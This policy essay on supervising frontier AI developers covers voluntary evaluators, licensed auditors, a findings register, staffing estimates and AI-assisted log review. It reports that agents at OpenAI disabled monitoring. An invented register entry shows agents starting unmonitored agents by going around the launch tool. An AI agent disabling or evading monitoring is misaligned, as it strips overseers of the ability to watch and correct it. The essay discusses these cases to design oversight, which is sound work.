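The biggest omission is that nobody is responsible for testing whether OpenAI made the repairs it promised in July. Apollo or METR may discover that a safeguard failed, but, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on its scope in November.

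### The cases for and against voluntary arrangements

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. METR was working inside Anthropic a month after Amodei's pledge, while New York's law takes effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. Voluntary arrangements also draw on people whom governments struggle to hire. A new public supervisor might need years to assemble a team as experienced as METR's or Apollo's.

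They can also reach the stage of development where the incidents happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo benefits if companies accept this, but the argument is sound. The EU's power over models still in testing is disputed and SB 53 provides only summaries, whereas an evaluator working inside the company can observe development directly.

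Companies may be more open with investigators who cannot fine them, since lawyers have good reason to be careful with documents that will end up in court. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack on site, while California complains that its subpoenas produced very little.

The same investigation shows how limited voluntary access can be. The three researchers first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That gave them at most 18 working days between them to investigate an attack involving hundreds of agents. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI and is not neutral,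 but the investigators themselves made these admissions.

The main argument against voluntary arrangements is that the company sets the terms. It chooses the evaluator, negotiates the scope and can decline to renew. Between September and November, OpenAI reduced its offer from employee-level access to four limited pilots, and no authority could hold it to the original promise. Even as a moral commitment, the accord binds only its six signatories. A developer can legally refuse to admit any evaluator, and the most careless company is probably the least likely to volunteer.

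Anthropic agreed to much better terms without being compelled to, so voluntary access does not have to be as weak as it is in OpenAI's pilots. But the difference in access makes the two companies hard to compare. If METR publishes more faults at Anthropic next year than the four assessors publish at OpenAI, the most likely explanation will be that METR could see more.

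## What a supervisor of frontier AI developers would need

METR can publish the problems it finds at Anthropic, but nobody in the American government has to check that Anthropic fixes them. Several proposals would fill this gap, differing mainly over who should inspect developers: public officials, government-licensed private firms, or evaluators invited by the companies. Another option is to wait until there are better standards to inspect against.

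### Who should do the inspecting

Wills wants a public supervisor, and would prohibit companies from training models above a computing threshold unless they submit to supervision. Officials would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good practice between developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint, would have government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the outset. They would judge whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually help check that developers follow their frameworks, but only government examiners would judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

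One serious objection is that a supervisor with wide discretion might favour companies that please the White House. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. ARI would limit the supervisor's discretion. For example, an emergency order to halt development would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Politics can also influence decisions about AI when there is no supervisor. Thomas recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, a restriction that the government later lifted after informal negotiations. A supervisor that had to follow published criteria and answer to a judge would be an improvement on that process.

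Private auditing has more support in Congress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information check developers' safety claims, and that an "auditor of auditors" hold the auditors to account. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would write a version of this into law. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. Every six months, the verifier would tell the company and the Commerce Department whether the company's safety framework was adequate.

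The developer would choose its verifier, which King considers a strength because no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent. But a developer may not want a strict one either, and in Gujarat the auditors that factories chose for themselves missed or concealed most violations. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a firm that does biased or shoddy work, but that threat is only credible if somebody repeats enough of the work to detect the problems. ARI handles this better. In its final phase, the developer would pick one verifier for each type of risk, the government would assign another, and officials would still do some of the examinations themselves.

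Some critics worry instead that verifiers will be too powerful. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, warns that a handful of qualified firms could become a bottleneck for new developers. The bill partly addresses this by reserving the most demanding assessments for the largest companies and having the GAO examine the market for verifiers every year. According to the newsletter, Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

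Thomas prefers a third kind of body, in which the industry writes and enforces its own rules under a government agency, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Google, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed versions of the idea. Developers might write rules that suit them, so Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and let the agency impose its own rule if the industry's response was inadequate. These are good safeguards, but the agency would need its own experts to recognise an inadequate rule.

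Evaluators based inside companies, such as METR's team at Anthropic, need the company's permission to work there and cannot order repairs. A law could address both weaknesses by requiring companies to give evaluators access and by sending unresolved findings to an official who can order repairs.

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a frontier developer is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible, so a law passed now might require poor tests for years. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Christoph describes a proposal to move them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether technical standards were ready, and the EU adopted a delay in July 2026. But the lack of good tests is a better argument against detailed rules than against supervision. Wills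 points out that officials can build expertise and an early warning system while holding off on rigid rules. Good standards will also depend on knowing what goes wrong inside the companies, and a government won't learn that if it waits to supervise them.

None of the American proposals is law. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released an outline of a revised bill on November 19 that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a chance to pass rules when they retake Congress in 2027, but that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. A supervisor's needs will be much the same whichever body does the inspecting.

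### An inventory and the right to check it

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", a practical reason to look at the whole company. A developer may have research models it never releases, previews for partners, customised copies for large clients and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An inspector who sees only the flagship model could correctly conclude that it is well controlled but miss a much riskier one.

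The inventory should therefore list every significant model, including those used only inside the company. For each one, it should state who can use the model, what tools and permissions the model has, and which monitoring covers it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before they begin a frontier training run, which would put a model on the list before it is trained.

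Examiners can check the list against records of computing power. Suppose a developer's data centres supplied 100 million chip-hours in a quarter and the listed models account for 91 million. The other 9 million might be idle time and failed jobs, or an undeclared training run. Brundage and colleagues note that such gaps may mean a company doesn't fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead its auditors. If the developer rents its chips, the supervisor can ask the cloud company for the same figures.

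Examiners also need access to internal documents and logs, and the right to interview any employee without a manager present. ARI also proposes quarterly reports on how far AI systems are automating the developer's own research, and a report within four business days of any material change. The reports would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person examined. Both figures are easier to audit than a company's estimate of how many researchers its models replace.

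This access would make the supervisor a target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices. A supervisor that worked this way would have little need for its own copy of a model's weights, so hackers would have less to steal from it.

### Rules for closing and escalating findings

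The supervisor should record every finding in a register, with its root cause, the person responsible for the repair, a deadline and a test for closing it. The supervisor and the developer should agree on the test before the repair begins, because afterwards both will be tempted to accept whatever the repair has achieved. The test should include a recheck some months later, which would have revealed the failed repair at the fictional Larkfield Systems.

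Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A register could apply the same idea to closed findings. If a repair depends on particular software, the company should have to tell the supervisor when it replaces that software, and examiners should test the repair again.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asked for more ways to make companies close gaps before a risk becomes that serious. Without them, officials could only write a letter or suspend the model. The table below gives one possible set of steps. The 72-hour limit comes from ARI, and the other periods are illustrative.

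| Trigger | Response | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable remediation plan within 30 days | The supervisor writes the plan | Head of the team for that company |
| A missed deadline or failed closure test | A formal order within 14 days | Director of supervision |
| A second failed test, or a repeat finding within two years | A fine or a limit on using the affected systems, within 30 days | Head of the agency, who must notify the inspector general |
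| Evidence of imminent severe harm | An immediate halt, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Nobody |

An official who grants an exception should record the reason and an expiry date. This keeps the discretion that Federal Reserve officials defended after SVB failed, but lets an auditor count the exceptions. If directors postponed half of all formal orders, either the deadlines would be unrealistic or the supervisor would be reluctant to act, and the recorded reasons should help the auditor tell which.

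### A sample entry in the register

Quillmark is an invented developer. Its employees use AI agents for research, and the agents can start further agents to help them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agents can start other agents that nobody monitors |
| Recorded against | Quillmark's procedure for launching agents, for all models and computing clusters |
| Discovery | January 12, 2027. Examiners compared a week of computing records with monitoring records. Of 18,400 agent sessions, 1,472 (8%) had no monitoring record. All of these used a research model that Quillmark has never released |
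| Severity | Urgent, because the agents could edit training code |
| Interim limit | From January 20, agents may not start other agents |
| First explanation | One team's configuration error. Examiners rejected this on January 29 because three teams had the same gap |
| Root cause | Monitoring starts when an employee uses the launch tool, but agents can bypass the tool and go directly to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips |
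| Remediation plan | Agreed February 10. The scheduler will refuse any session without monitoring. Responsible: head of infrastructure. Deadline: March 31 |
| Closure test | No success in 300 attempts to start an unmonitored session; a monitoring record for every session in a month; both checks repeated at least 90 days later on the newest model |
| First test | April 6: failed. Four of 300 attempts succeeded, all on a cluster with an older scheduler |
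| Exception | April 9: the director postpones the formal order to May 7, because the interim limit is still in force and Quillmark can replace the old scheduler by April 30 |
| Second test | May 4: none of 300 attempts succeeded. The interim limit ended on May 5, and all 81,260 sessions from then until June 4 had monitoring records |
| Recheck | August 2: none of 300 attempts succeeded on a model introduced in July. All 96,415 sessions in July had monitoring records |
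| Closure | August 9, 2027, signed by an examiner from another company's team |

Because the examiners recorded the finding against the launch procedure, Quillmark could not close it by retiring the research model.

The closure test has limits. If 1% of attempts could still succeed, there would be about a 5% chance that all 300 would fail (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The attempts also cover only the routes that the testers thought of. The test therefore also compares records, which could reveal an unmonitored session however it started.

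### How many people it would take

The assumptions in this staffing estimate are invented. Suppose the supervisor has a team of 12 for each of six developers, plus 30 technical testers whom all the teams share. Each developer receives 50 findings a year. Following up each finding takes 40 hours, and each follow-up examiner has 1,200 working hours a year for this, as in the earlier estimate for aviation inspectors. One post in five is vacant.

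Follow-up takes 6 × 50 × 40 = 12,000 hours, or ten people. The supervisor needs 72 + 30 + 10 = 112 people at work. If a fifth of its posts are empty, it needs 112 ÷ 0.8 = 140 posts to have that many. This total leaves out lawyers and administrators, but it is close to the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for the EU.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Posts needed |
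|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 3 to 10 | 89 to 208 |
| People per team | 12 | 6 to 20 | 95 to 200 |
| Shared testers | 30 | 15 to 60 | 121 to 178 |
| Vacancy rate | 20% | 5% to 33% | 118 to 167 |
| Follow-up hours per finding | 40 | 20 to 120 | 134 to 165 |

The number of developers affects the total most, followed closely by the size of each team. Having 10% more developers would add about 7% to the total, and 10% larger teams would add about 6%, so this ranking doesn't depend only on the ranges chosen. Legislators largely decide how many developers are supervised when they set the threshold for supervision. ARI's blueprint covers any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in a year, which could include many more companies than the FRONTIER Act's top tier. If a legislature lowers the threshold without raising the budget, the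 supervisor's teams will have to be smaller.

Tripling the follow-up time for each finding adds only 25 posts. In aviation and banking, closed findings often recurred, so a supervisor short of money should probably cut other work before follow-up.

Money need not be the main obstacle. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If the 30 testers earned that and the other 82 people cost $200,000 each, the annual wage bill would be about $46 million. Six developers that just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would together spend $20 billion a year, so a levy of about 0.2% of that spending would cover the wage bill. According to King, an earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

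The harder part is getting permission to pay such salaries. Thomas argues that Congress could in theory exempt a regulator from civil service pay but in practice never lets officials earn $1 million, which is one of his main reasons for preferring an industry body. Britain's experience suggests that a government can pay enough to attract some experienced staff. Transformer reports that its AI Security Institute pays more than typical civil service jobs and had about 250 staff by August 2025, including senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI. But the institute only advises, and a supervisor may find it harder to attract researchers if the job is largely checking other people's fixes.

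Secondments could help with this. Thomas proposes borrowing engineers from developers for the committees that draft rules, while permanent staff handle enforcement. This division is sensible because an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI should not decide whether OpenAI has fixed a problem the supervisor found. A supervisor could also exchange testers with the British institute or the European AI Office, whose staff face the same technical problems and would not be returning to jobs at a developer.

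### Using AI to supervise AI

Developers produce far more records than any team can read. Suppose a supervisor receives logs of a million agent sessions, 100 of which contain a serious breach, and each takes a person ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take about 139 people a full year. An AI tool that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would leave 10,089 to read, which one person could do in about 17 months. More than 99% of the flagged sessions would be false alarms, and the tool would miss ten breaches. Without it, though, examiners could read only a small sample of the logs.

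Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a company to hand over. Summaries are riskier than flags, because an examiner can open a flagged session to see whether the tool was right, but can't tell from a summary alone what it omits. An AI's conclusion should never be the only basis for opening or closing a finding, given how poorly the investigators of the Hugging Face attack rated their AI agents' judgement.

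The most capable AI tools also come from the companies that supervisors oversee. If examiners used OpenAI's model to read OpenAI's logs, the company might be able to see what they were looking for, and it could change the model or withdraw access during a dispute. The model might also miss the same things as OpenAI's own monitoring, especially if OpenAI had used a similar model to build it. Using a rival's model would reduce these problems but make the supervisor dependent on another company it oversees. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would run on the supervisor's own computers and stay the same until the supervisor replaced it, though it might be less capable.

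The supervisor can partly measure how well tools find breaches in logs. It could plant 50 known breaches in a set of logs and count how many each tool finds, or give the same logs to models from two companies and have a person read every session on which they disagree. Planted breaches test only how well a tool finds the kinds of breach that somebody thought to plant, so examiners should still read a random sample of unflagged sessions.

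### Where the comparison with older industries weakens

Regional suppliers to American banks may go four years between examinations. A frontier developer can replace its main model several times in that period, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Even the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would partly describe systems the company had already changed. A company's procedures for testing, monitoring and restricting its models probably change more slowly. Bank supervision is therefore a better guide to overseeing developers than the FAA's approval of individual aircraft designs, because it concentrates on how a company manages risk.

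There is also less agreement about what counts as a weakness. The NRC can estimate how much a faulty relay changes the frequency of core damage, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a gap in the monitoring of AI agents. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes broad principles, such as that AI systems should be "safe and secure", from specific rules. Many early findings would have to rest on principles, and companies would dispute them. ARI would stop further development or deployment until a dispute about a safeguard was resolved. This would discourage companies from stalling, but it would give examiners great power over them on questions where the examiners may be wrong. Examiners' findings would be easier to defend if they began with breaches of a developer's own written commitments, although a developer can avoid such breaches by promising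 little.

Most of the people who could settle such disputes work for the developers. ARI and Brundage et al. both want to restrict moves between a developer and its examiners, but this would shrink an already small pool of experts. A reasonable compromise would be a long waiting period for officials who close findings or grant exceptions, and a short one for testers, because a colleague can reproduce their results.

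Unlike aircraft parts, AI systems can also interfere with their own supervision. Agents at OpenAI, for example, were able to disable monitoring. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

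However, supervising AI developers could be easier in one respect, because a supervisor with the necessary access could check repairs far more often than the FAA or the NRC can. The FAA cannot reassemble a delivered 737 to see whether workers leave out the bolts again. But much of what an AI agent does can be logged, and testers can repeat the same experiment hundreds of times on a copy of the system.
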